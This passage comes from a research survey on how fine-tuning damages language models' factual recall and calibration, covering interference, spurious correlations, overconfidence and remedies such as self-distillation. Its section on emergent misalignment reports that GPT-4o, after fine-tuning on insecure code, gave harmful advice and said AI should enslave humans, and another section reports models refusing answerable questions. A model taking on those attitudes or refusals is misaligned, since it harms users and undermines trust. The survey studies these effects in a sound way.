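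However, the formula is hard to reconcile with the experiment's results. An average similarity of 0.45 gives a million identifiers an *S* of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like strings can reach at most 10,000, even if every one overlaps completely with the old key. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. The overlap that matters may be much smaller than the measured similarity. The identifiers' pushes towards different countries could also have largely cancelled out if all the identifiers overlap with Milan to a similar degree, because the researchers assigned countries evenly.

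Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and list its simplifications. It assumes that the new answers are all different and that none matches the old fact's answer, but the experiment repeated countries and included Italy, the old fact's answer. It also holds the keys fixed, although the drift measurements show that they moved. The account explains why similar facts should interfere, but it cannot yet predict how much the language model will forget.

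### Attention to the name in the question

Dang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on their finding that attention to a person's name fell along with accuracy. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. At each layer, it gives those tokens weights that sum to one, and tokens with higher weights contribute more. Dang and colleagues measured the weight on a person's name at the point where the model begins to state a fact about that person, and averaged it over layers 12 to 24 of 28, where it was highest.

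*Attention Satisfies* (2023) found that attention to the named entity was lower when a model's factual answer was wrong. But attention was also lower for lesser-known entities, so obscurity could have caused both the low attention and the error.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) offers a theory of how training could weaken a model's attention to the subject of a question. It analyses a very small model with one attention layer, in which a question consists of a subject and a token for the type of question. The subject receives attention *a* and the question type 1 − *a*. Suppose someone's occupation is "botanist". Their name contributes 4*a* to the score for "botanist", while the question type contributes 2(1 − *a*) to the score for "actor", a common answer to such questions. The model answers correctly if *a* is above 1/3.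 If the fact is less well stored and the name contributes only *a*, then *a* must be above 2/3. If training lowers *a* from 0.7 to 0.5, the model therefore starts to answer wrongly on the weakly stored fact but still answers correctly on the strongly stored one, although both facts are still in its parameters.

Each training step in this model shifts attention towards whichever token is currently more useful for producing the training answer. That token is the subject's name when the fact is well stored, but it can be the question type when the fact is poorly stored, since the question type at least suggests a plausible answer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that shifting attention towards the question type lowers attention to every subject in questions of that type, including subjects the model knows well.

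They tested this on real models with questions about countries, sports and occupations. All the training answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and the subjects were either famous, like Chrysler, or obscure. Test questions had other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on famous subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. Llama-7B's attention to the subject was also higher after training on the famous ones. The obscure facts were all true, and some may have been in the pre-training data, so the lower accuracy doesn't require entirely new facts.

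To check whether weaker attention causes errors, Dang and colleagues repeated their training with a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. This substantially reduced the loss of accuracy on the type of fact with unknown people and on real questions. But on the real questions, attention to the name fell further than it had without the penalty. The penalty may have helped by restricting changes to the model in general. It also lowered accuracy by 3.7% when the model trained only on known facts. The experiment shows that the attention layers affect accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that reduced attention to the name causes the errors.

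### Similar wording and similar meaning

Dang and colleagues also examined how the damage spreads to other tasks. They trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested them on rewritten versions about people the models had already learned about. One original question asked whether someone's birth year was an odd number. One rewritten version used similar wording but changed the meaning, asking whether the year was even. Another kept the meaning but changed the wording, asking whether the year could "be classified under the category of odd values".

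| Test question | Words shared with the training question | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording reduced the damage far more than changing the meaning did. Dang and colleagues suggest that attention lost by the name goes to the surrounding words, so the damage is greatest for questions that share those words. But the changes in meaning were often small. For example, working out whether a year is odd or whether it is even requires the same fact and almost the same calculation. The results show that shared wording matters among closely related questions, but they don't show how far the damage would spread between questions with very different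 meanings.

### Separating overlap from attention

The attention and overlap explanations predict many of the same results, including that weakly stored facts are more vulnerable and that surface similarity spreads damage. But in the overlap explanation the similarity that matters is between names, while in the attention explanation it is mainly between questions.

The invented-names test supports the overlap explanation, because it used the same question throughout and random identifiers did little harm. If learning unknown facts weakened attention to every subject in that question, the identifiers should have been harmful too. The damage also does not seem to depend on changes to the attention layers' own parameters. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, on a mixture of real known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts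 ended at 78.2%, almost the same as the 78.0% after training the whole model. Attention weights could still have changed, because training the feed-forward layers alters the input to later attention layers.

The two teams may have reached different conclusions because they trained their models for different lengths of time. Dang and colleagues usually trained for three passes and found the worst damage where a type of fact had no known examples. After so few passes, a model has memorised few of the new facts and can lower its loss by ignoring the names. Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned the new facts, which it can do only by using the names. Weak attention to the names may therefore cause more of the early damage, while overlap may cause more of the later damage.

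A more direct test would vary the names and the wording separately. Researchers could teach the model new facts using either the question "Which country is X located in?" or a differently worded one, then ask about real places using the original question.

| New facts used in training | Damage predicted by overlap | Damage predicted by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like places, same wording | Large | Large |
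| Name-like places, different wording | Large | Small |
| Random identifiers, same wording | Small | Large |
| Random identifiers, different wording | Small | Small |

Kaplan and colleagues ran the versions with the same wording, but neither team ran the other versions. It would also help to measure attention to real place names during these runs and to repeat them without any known facts in the training data.

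### A geometric limit on local changes

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, ask a more general question: can fine-tuning on a few examples leave other outputs unchanged? They measure spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs:

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|f_{\text{after}}(x) - f_{\text{before}}(x)\bigr\|^2$$

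The effect of learning one answer on another is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output for an input *x* is the dot product θ · *x*, where θ is a vector of parameters. Suppose the output for the input (1, 0) is 1 too low. Training adds a multiple of that input to θ, so it corrects the error by adding (1, 0). This changes the output for any other input by that input's dot product with (1, 0). The output for (0.8, 0.6) rises by 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 because that input has a component in the direction of the training input. The output for (0, 1) doesn't change because that input is perpendicular to the training input. If half the other inputs are (0.8, 0.6) and half are (0, 1), the spillover is half the average squared change, or ½ × (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.16.

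In a neural network, how much learning one example changes the answer to another depends on their gradients. An input's gradient lists how much the output for that input would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training moves the parameters along the gradients of the training examples, which also changes the output for any other input whose gradient is not at right angles to that move. Two inputs that look nothing alike can have similar gradients, so training on one can change the answer to the other.

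Awasthi and colleagues define an overlap γ between the training examples and the other inputs. They consider every direction in which the training examples could move the parameters, and find the one that changes the other outputs least. γ² is at most the average squared change per unit of movement in that direction. In the linear example, (1, 0) is the only direction, and the largest possible γ² is (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32. Their theorem states that

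$$\text{Spill} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\alpha\,\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where *r*₀ contains the errors on the training examples before fine-tuning, α is a scaling factor for the outputs, σ_max limits how strongly a parameter change can affect the training outputs, and *c* is a constant.

The proof first shows that the parameters must move at least about ‖*r*₀‖/(ασ_max) to correct the errors, because a smaller movement can't change the training outputs enough. If there are few examples and the movement is still fairly small, nearly all of it lies along the original gradients of the training examples. Each unit of movement along these gradients changes the other outputs by at least γ on average, so some spillover is unavoidable.

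Keeping the parameters close to their starting values may not prevent spillover. Awasthi and colleagues trained a small network with one attention layer and penalised changes to its parameters. The parameters moved much less, but the spillover remained large when the overlap was large. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen. Penalising changes from an earlier copy of the model left forgetting near 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to impede learning of the new facts.

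In other experiments, Awasthi and colleagues changed the correct outputs for 32 training examples and measured the effect on a separate group of inputs. The effect grew as the two groups shared more directions, and also when they spread the separate group more widely, which placed it farther from the training examples. They conclude that distance between inputs does not predict spillover. But the increase with wider spread is unsurprising, because in a linear model the same parameter change alters the output more when the input is larger.

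The theorem applies only to a limited extent to language models. It assumes a squared loss, while language models normally train on token probabilities. Its guarantee also depends on the direction with the least effect, so it tends to weaken as examples are added, and little of it may remain for fine-tuning sets with thousands of examples. The experiments used only simple models, and Awasthi and colleagues say that real language models need more detailed study. Most importantly for hallucination, the theorem is about whether outputs change, not whether they become false. A changed output may go from wrong to right, and a small change in a score may not alter the answer.

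### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's apparent attitudes. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose example answers contained security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. For example, it gave harmful advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

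Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching, so the insecure code alone isn't enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the training examples imply. Other teams have found internal features linked to a harmful persona, which become more active after this kind of training and also affect unrelated answers. Awasthi and colleagues offer overlapping gradients as a possible explanation but have not tested it on these models.

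Misaligned answers were more common when the researchers asked the model to reply in a code format like that of its training examples, which somewhat resembles the wording effect in factual questions. But misalignment was much stronger in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in weaker models, whereas fine-tuning on unknown facts causes substantial forgetting even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

In the main test, another language model scored answers for harm rather than accuracy. An answer that praises a dictator may contain no factual error, and a model that gives dangerous medical advice may still be able to state the correct advice when asked differently. The models trained on insecure code differed markedly from the controls on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so harmful answers and false ones can occur in the same model. But TruthfulQA alone cannot show whether a model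 has lost a fact or can still recall it but states something false.

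## Why the errors are confident: spurious correlations

Interference can explain why a model loses a fact, but not why it confidently gives a wrong answer instead. If learning about new places weakens the link between Milan and Italy, the model might become unsure about Milan, or it may rely on an association that is usually right. Researchers call such an association a spurious correlation when it holds in the training data but not in the case at hand.

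### A surname and a birthplace

Suppose a training set covers people born in 100 cities, and people called Volkov tend to come from Moscow. With probability ρ, the surname fixes the birthplace as Moscow. Otherwise the birthplace is a random choice from all 100 cities. A model that has learned this pattern, and knows nothing else about a particular Volkov, should give Moscow the probability

$$P(\text{Moscow} \mid \text{Volkov}) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{100}$$

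and every other city (1 − ρ)/100. With ρ at 0.9, that is 90.1% for Moscow and 0.1% for each of the others.

Suppose about 90% of people named Volkov come from Moscow, but Anna Volkov comes from Lisbon. A model whose training data doesn't include her will say she comes from Moscow, with 90% confidence. That confidence is well calibrated across all Volkovs, but it is the same for the exceptions, so it can't be used to tell that Anna is one of them.

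The association can also outweigh something the model remembers. Suppose a few mentions of Anna in the training data left a trace that favours Lisbon over any other city by 100 to 1. An ideal reasoner would multiply Lisbon's probability by 100, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one.

| ρ | Moscow, Anna unknown | Lisbon, Anna unknown | Moscow, faint memory | Lisbon, faint memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
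| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.5% | 33.8% | 33.4% |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 0.1% | 82.0% | 9.1% |

This suggests how forgetting could produce a confident error. If the memory originally favoured Lisbon by 10,000 to 1, the model would give Lisbon 91% even with ρ at 0.9. If fine-tuning weakened the memory to 100 to 1, the model would give Moscow 82%. Without the surname pattern, the same weakening would lower Lisbon from 99% to 50%, so the model would still answer correctly, but with less confidence. These figures are only an illustration, because language models need not combine evidence this neatly.

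### Twenty thousand invented people

In the Tsinghua University study *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues tested the effect of spurious correlations. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including a birth city, a university and an employer, and used a parameter, ρ, to set how strongly a surname predicted an attribute. They trained small models from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, each in 50 different wordings, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers covering half of that group. The descriptions contained no errors for the models to copy.

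They then tried several standard methods of detecting hallucinations. The simplest is perplexity, which is low when the model gave its own answer a high probability:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the answer's *i*th token and *N* is the number of tokens. Two other methods used entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Another used attention patterns, and the last was a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts hallucination from the model's internal activations.

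In the test, the model had to give the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and 2,000 fictitious people, whose names were made by changing the middle names of the first group. Any birthplace it gave for a fictitious person was made up. Some methods separated the two groups well when ρ was 0, but all became less accurate as ρ rose, and most were of little use at 0.9. Wang, Dong and colleagues plot these results but don't report the numbers.

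The surname example shows why perplexity fails. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model assigns to it. If a model assigns 95% probability to its answer for a familiar person's birthplace, the perplexity is 1.05. For an unfamiliar Volkov, it is 100 when ρ is 0 but only 1.11 when ρ is 0.9, almost the same as for the familiar person. The probe's decline is more surprising, because a model's activations could encode that a name is unfamiliar even if its output does not reflect this. The activations may still contain this information in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

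The models seemed to be using the surname. As ρ rose, their answers about strangers matched the surname's assigned attribute more often. Detection also got worse in SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model that the researchers trained further on the invented biographies mixed with ordinary web text.

### Training the models to refuse

Wang, Dong and colleagues also added questions about strangers to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. They gave the strangers the same mix of names as the known people, so the models could not learn to refuse certain names. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about new strangers and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

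The errors on known people were mostly unnecessary refusals. A closer analysis of one medium-sized model found that these refusals caused nearly all the lost accuracy and that the model almost never gave a false answer about a known person. The correlation had made refusals less selective, so the model invented answers about people outside its training data and declined to answer about people in it. Refusal training on one attribute also did not carry over to the others. In the hallucination-tax experiment, by contrast, rewarding refusals on unanswerable mathematics also increased them on factual questions.

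A further experiment introduced the correlation during fine-tuning. The researchers tied questions about a person's profession to one fixed wording and varied the strength of the link. Perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly without this correlation and very poorly when it was strong. When they applied the fixed wording only to strangers in the refusal data, the models again refused fewer strangers and answered less accurately about known people. A pattern in the wording of fine-tuning data can therefore cause problems similar to those caused by a pattern in the facts.

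The main tests measure whether the model can recognise that a person is unfamiliar, which is a little different from whether its answer is false. At high ρ, a guess about a real but unfamiliar Volkov would usually be right. The results also don't separate out known people who break the surname pattern, like Anna, although the association does the most harm in their case.

### Associations in large models

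Nobody outside the developers can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang, Dong and colleagues estimated the strength of associations from Wikipedia. They put short factual questions from a collection called SimpleQA to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and took each model's most common answer in ten attempts. They then calculated how often the names in the question and the answer occur together:

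$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention at least one}}$$

When *J* was higher, the models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently. For GPT-OSS and Qwen3, the two models whose internals the researchers could inspect, every detection method got worse as *J* rose. On the 20% of questions with the highest *J*, most methods were barely better than chance.

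When the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, it named the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had a *J* of 0.0785 with the association and 0.0099 with the academy. Adve's name also had a higher *J* with the association (0.0006) than with the academy (0.0002).

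The rise in confidence is weak evidence by itself, because names also occur together when true and well-known facts connect them, and a model should be more confident about those facts. The decline in detection is stronger evidence because it reflects how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones within a group. Still, the groups may differ in subject and difficulty as well as in the strength of the association.

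An association can also override information in the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of someone who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, error rates were 3.6% for a Gemini model, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The questions required no obscure facts, so forgetting is an unlikely cause.

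### Why a learner that generalises must be confident

Wang, Dong and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler learner. Its inputs are points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1. In some regions 99% of the labels agree, as when people with a given surname nearly all come from one city. Elsewhere each label is chosen by a coin flip, so the learner can get them right only by memorising each one. The learner outputs a number, and its distance from zero serves as the learner's confidence.

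A learner could memorise every training point and output zero for everything else. It would be confident only about points it had seen, so its hallucinations would be trivial to detect, but it would have learned nothing that applied to new points. At the other extreme, a learner with a penalty on complicated solutions learns the regular regions and ignores the coin flips, so it is not confident even about some training points.

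The theorem concerns learners that memorise the training data and still predict new points well. Given enough data, such a learner's confidence at a new point in a regular region approaches 0.98, the difference between 99% and 1%. Its answers there will therefore pass any threshold below 0.98. The learner generalises by answering new questions based on their resemblance to old ones, and its answers will be confident where that resemblance has been a reliable guide.

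The proof covers kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide neural networks under certain conditions, and applies only to detectors that use a confidence threshold. It also counts every answer about an unseen point as a hallucination, although in the regular regions those answers would be right 99% of the time. The proof shows that confidence does not indicate whether a model has seen a fact, but not that the model's confident answers are usually false.

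### Confidence that keeps growing

Models probably acquire most of these associations in pre-training, but fine-tuning can raise their confidence in the resulting answers. The usual training loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This loss never reaches zero, so training continues to raise *p* even when the right answer is already the most probable.

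With two possible answers, *p* depends on how far the correct answer leads in the model's scores, by the same formula as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a model answers every training question correctly with a lead of 2. Doubling its scores raises *p* from 88% to 98% and cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 without changing any answer. If the scores on new questions double too, the model's confidence in a wrong answer with a lead of 1 rises from 73% to 88%.

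Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found this pattern when they fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions. Between an early and a late point in training, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%, while its calibration error rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7%, and its calibration error rose from 2.4% to 3.1%.

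They also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, and tested it on other question sets. Its calibration error was 6.5% on ARC-Easy, 18.3% on harder science questions and 25.4% on common-sense questions. Difficulty seems to explain much of the gap between the two science sets, because a copy trained directly on the harder questions still had an error of 17.2%. When Xie and colleagues added penalties that kept the model close to an early copy of itself, the error fell to 9.3% on the harder science questions and 12.5% on the common-sense ones. They do not report the original model's error on these tests, so the total effect of fine-tuning is unclear.

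Confidence grows fastest on material the model already knows. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B on question sets of equal size, varying the share of questions it could already answer. When it already knew all of them, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates but its confidence kept rising, and its average confidence exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it knew none of them, accuracy and confidence rose together. Calibration followed the same pattern on two other collections of science and mathematics questions.

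The experiments on unknown facts suggest training only on familiar facts, which protects a model's recall but may make it overconfident. The two results come from different tasks, since Wang, Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where a model can often work out an answer it did not know. Removing a quarter of the familiar questions improved calibration on one collection and worsened it on another.

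*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested twelve ways of measuring a model's confidence during ten passes of fine-tuning and found that their usefulness could drop sharply from one pass to the next.

### Distorted features

Fine-tuning may also damage the general features that a model learned in pre-training. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a new output layer. On average over ten pairs of training and test datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in training (85% against 83%) but less accurate on different kinds of image (59% against 66%).

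Their explanation is that the output layer and the features change together, but the features change only in directions that the training data cover. Suppose the correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The pre-trained features give both inputs a weight of 1, and an output layer multiplies their weighted sum by *v*, which starts at 0. All the training examples have *x*₂ = 0. Linear probing sets *v* to 2, which is correct for both inputs. Full fine-tuning changes *v* and the weight on *x*₁ together. If the steps are very small, *v* ends at about 1.25 and the weight on *x*₁ at about 1.6. Their product is 2, so the model's outputs on the training examples are correct. But the weight on *x*₂ is still 1, so the model multiplies *x*₂ by 1.25 instead of 2.

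If *v* is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, no error is left to correct and the features stay as they were. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the output layer first and then the whole network, which gave accuracy 10 points higher than full fine-tuning on images unlike the training ones. Their theory also predicts that stopping early does not help. But they found that full fine-tuning could work better when the new images closely resembled the training ones or the pre-trained features were poor.

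Later studies found similar changes in language models. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) tested RoBERTa, a small language model, on 13 classification tasks and found that training the output layer first reduced the change in features. But training in this order also enlarged the output layer's weights, which can harm calibration. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that it only delays the distortion of features.

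In larger models, the type of fine-tuning matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and found that supervised fine-tuning shifted its internal representations more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks that involved no reasoning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning first improved reasoning on unfamiliar problems and later harmed it, and that reinforcement learning mainly restored the lost ability. But a smaller shift in representations does not guarantee fewer hallucinations, because Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning in the experiments that greatly increased invented tool calls.

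Kumar's explanation may apply only partly to chatbots. An image classifier needs a new output layer, which starts out untrained and causes much of the distortion, while a chatbot normally keeps its output layer from pre-training. Distortion also explains errors better than it explains confidence. In the worked example, the output for *x*₂ was too small, and in a classifier smaller scores mean less confidence.

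There is a little evidence that fine-tuning the whole network increases reliance on misleading cues. *Belief-Sim* (2026) trained models to predict how susceptible people are to misinformation, then removed or altered a shortcut feature in the test examples. This changed 11% of the predictions from a fully fine-tuned Qwen model, but none from a version in which only the output layer was trained. For most other models, the effect was small with either method.

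### Does harder optimisation strengthen the association?

Fine-tuning can add new spurious associations. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) says that training updates cannot separate what makes an answer correct from what merely accompanies correct answers. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) shows this with a model trained to reason in internal states rather than words. When option C was correct in 75% of the training questions, about 70% of the trained model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for the original model. Accuracy fell only slightly after training, so a developer watching accuracy could easily have missed the bias.

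These studies vary the data, but the claim about over-aggressive fine-tuning also requires that optimising harder for a score increases reliance on spurious correlations, which Wang, Dong and colleagues did not test. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of preference training, with a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. More contamination often lowered accuracy, but on some mathematics tasks it made no difference or helped. They did not vary the length of training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) varied supervised training from 1.0 to 5.8 passes but did not vary a correlation.

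The experiment that comes closest to testing both is about tool use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for a Python program. They added an irrelevant formatting instruction to some of the questions and varied how often it appeared with the factual ones. They then added the same instruction to new mathematics problems, which a web search doesn't help solve.

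| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches, harder mathematics | Extra searches, school mathematics | Accuracy on school mathematics, without cue → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points | 93.4% → 81.6% |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 | 91.2% → 86.2% |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 | 89.6% → 87.2% |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.2% → 91.2% |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 | 94.6% → 91.4% |
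| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 | 91.0% → 91.4% |

The false association appeared only when the correlation was 80% or higher. It was also stronger on the task where the model improved more. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the harder mathematics problems barely moved, and cues attached to those problems led to little unnecessary use of Python. This fits the idea that successful optimisation strengthens a shortcut, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. The cue's meaning mattered too, since programming-related cues attached to the factual questions led to at most 3.5 points of extra searching. Every run lasted 30 updates, and the researchers trained each version only once.

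Other results suggest that optimisation can also weaken an association. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to rate image quality, with hints in the prompt. Training strengthened the models' dependence on the hints when they predicted the human ratings, and almost eliminated the initial dependence when they did not. In *Correlation or Causation* (2025), a measure of reliance on spurious features fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 reinforcement learning updates. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found that a flaw in multiple-choice training data had not become a shortcut after 60 updates, though longer training might have changed that.

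The effect of harder optimisation therefore seems to depend on whether the association helps raise the score. Confident wording would keep earning rewards from a reward model that scores it higher, but relying on a hint unrelated to the correct answer would not.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary both the strength of a correlation and the amount of optimisation while counting confident false statements. Researchers could do this with the invented biographies by fine-tuning copies of one model at several values of ρ, saving each copy at several points in training, and asking about known people who break the surname pattern. If over-optimisation strengthens the association, confident errors about those people should increase with further training, and increase faster at high ρ. Researchers could also ask about unrelated subjects to see whether confident errors increase there too.

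## Changes to training that reduce the damage, and their costs

Developers can limit the errors that fine-tuning causes in several ways. Most have drawbacks, such as the model learning fewer new facts, giving fewer correct answers or needing more computing time. Researchers have measured the benefits more carefully than the drawbacks.

### Stopping early and filtering the data

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy for factual forgetting. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with known and unknown facts, stopping at the peak would have kept accuracy on other known facts at 93% instead of 78%, but the model would have learned few of the new facts. Early stopping protects less when a whole type of fact is new, as in Dang and colleagues' experiment.

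A developer who doesn't need the new facts can remove them from the training data. With them removed, held-out accuracy ended at 96%. But the developer must first find out which facts are new to the model. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times, so sorting 16,000 questions would take 320,000 answers. The sorting would have to be repeated for another model, because different facts would be new to it.

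Developers can also keep the unfamiliar questions and replace their answers with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this, wrong answers fell by 35 percentage points and correct answers by 7.

### Limiting which layers change

Kaplan and colleagues also tried updating only the attention layers and freezing the rest of the model, because earlier work suggests that the feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. The model learned the question format and ended with 93.1% accuracy on held-out known facts, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it learned only 1% of the new facts, compared with 95%.

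This almost equals the peak accuracy of ordinary training. Freezing therefore gives about the same result as stopping at the right moment, but the developer doesn't have to find that moment. The attention layers in this model also have far fewer parameters than the feed-forward layers, so part of the effect may come from training fewer parameters.

### Self-distillation

A developer who wants the model to learn new facts needs another method. In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model from early in training (the teacher) restrains the version still in training (the student). Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained on all the facts with the loss

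$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_j^{(\tau)} \,\|\, q_j^{(\tau)}\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss, *M* is the set of token positions in the answer, and *pⱼ* and *qⱼ* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the possible tokens at position *j*. The temperature τ divides the models' scores before they are converted to probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues set τ to 0.5, which gives more weight to the teacher's most probable tokens, and λ to 1.

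The student can still learn, as an example with τ = 1 shows. Suppose the teacher places the invented town of Bergadena in Greece with 20% probability and in Italy with 40%, and the training answer is Greece. Ordinary training keeps pushing Greece towards 100%. The combined loss is lowest when each answer's probability is halfway between the teacher's value and the training target, which gives 60% for Greece and 20% for Italy. The student now answers "Greece", but training stops raising that answer's probability well short of 100%, so it is less able to alter the answers for real places such as Milan.

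Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, instead of 15, and ended at about 91%. The model learned nearly as many new facts as under ordinary training, with a gap of less than 1.5 points. The main drawback is the extra computation, because the teacher also has to process every training batch. In this experiment, someone also had to identify the known facts for the teacher's first pass.

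The benefit also appeared in fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions. To find facts to test, the researchers used a language model to mark the Alpaca examples that contained facts. They then turned those facts into short questions and held some of them out.

| Training on Alpaca | Answers a judge preferred | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
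| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both remedies left the model more accurate than it was before fine-tuning, probably because it had learned to answer in the expected form. Training only the attention layers lowered the model's score on the judge's preferences by about 3 points. The preferences in the table come from the fourth pass, where a developer would have stopped, but the factual accuracy comes from the end of training, so ordinary fine-tuning may have done less harm by the fourth pass than the table suggests.

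### Weight penalties and LoRA

Restricting how far the parameters move was much less effective in the same test. Kaplan and colleagues tried a penalty on any change from an early copy, ordinary weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero) and LoRA with small added matrices of several sizes. They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes most heavily in the parameters that matter most for known facts. Held-out accuracy was between 78% and 84% with all of these methods.

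One proposed explanation is that a small movement of the parameters can change an answer a great deal if it is in the wrong direction. Self-distillation penalises changes in the answers, whereas a limit on how far the parameters move ignores the direction.

### Known facts at the end of training

Dang and colleagues proposed KnownPatch, which adds a small number of known facts at the end of training. They started from the worst case, in which every fact in the main training data was new, and made known facts 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. For comparison, they trained another model on the same examples in random order.

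At 20%, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented biographies as one trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on real questions. Even 5% gave much better results than the shuffled version. The improvement extended to types of fact that the added examples did not cover, so the examples did more than reinforce particular facts.

KnownPatch takes little work because the developer needs to find only a few known facts instead of checking the whole data set. However, matching the comparison model on real questions is a low standard, because the corresponding model in their other experiments answered only about a fifth of them. The tests also measured recall of old facts, so they don't show how many new facts the model still knew after the final stage.

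### Unanswerable problems in reinforcement learning

Rewarding correct answers discourages a model from abstaining. One remedy is to include problems on which only abstaining earns a reward. Shi, Zhao and Song replaced 10% of their mathematics problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Abstaining earned 1 point on these problems and nothing on the others. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning on this mix. The last column is the unweighted average of five mathematics tests, calculated from the published scores.

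| Model | Refusals, UMWP (mathematics) | Refusals, SUM (mathematics) | Refusals, SelfAware (facts) | Accuracy, answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
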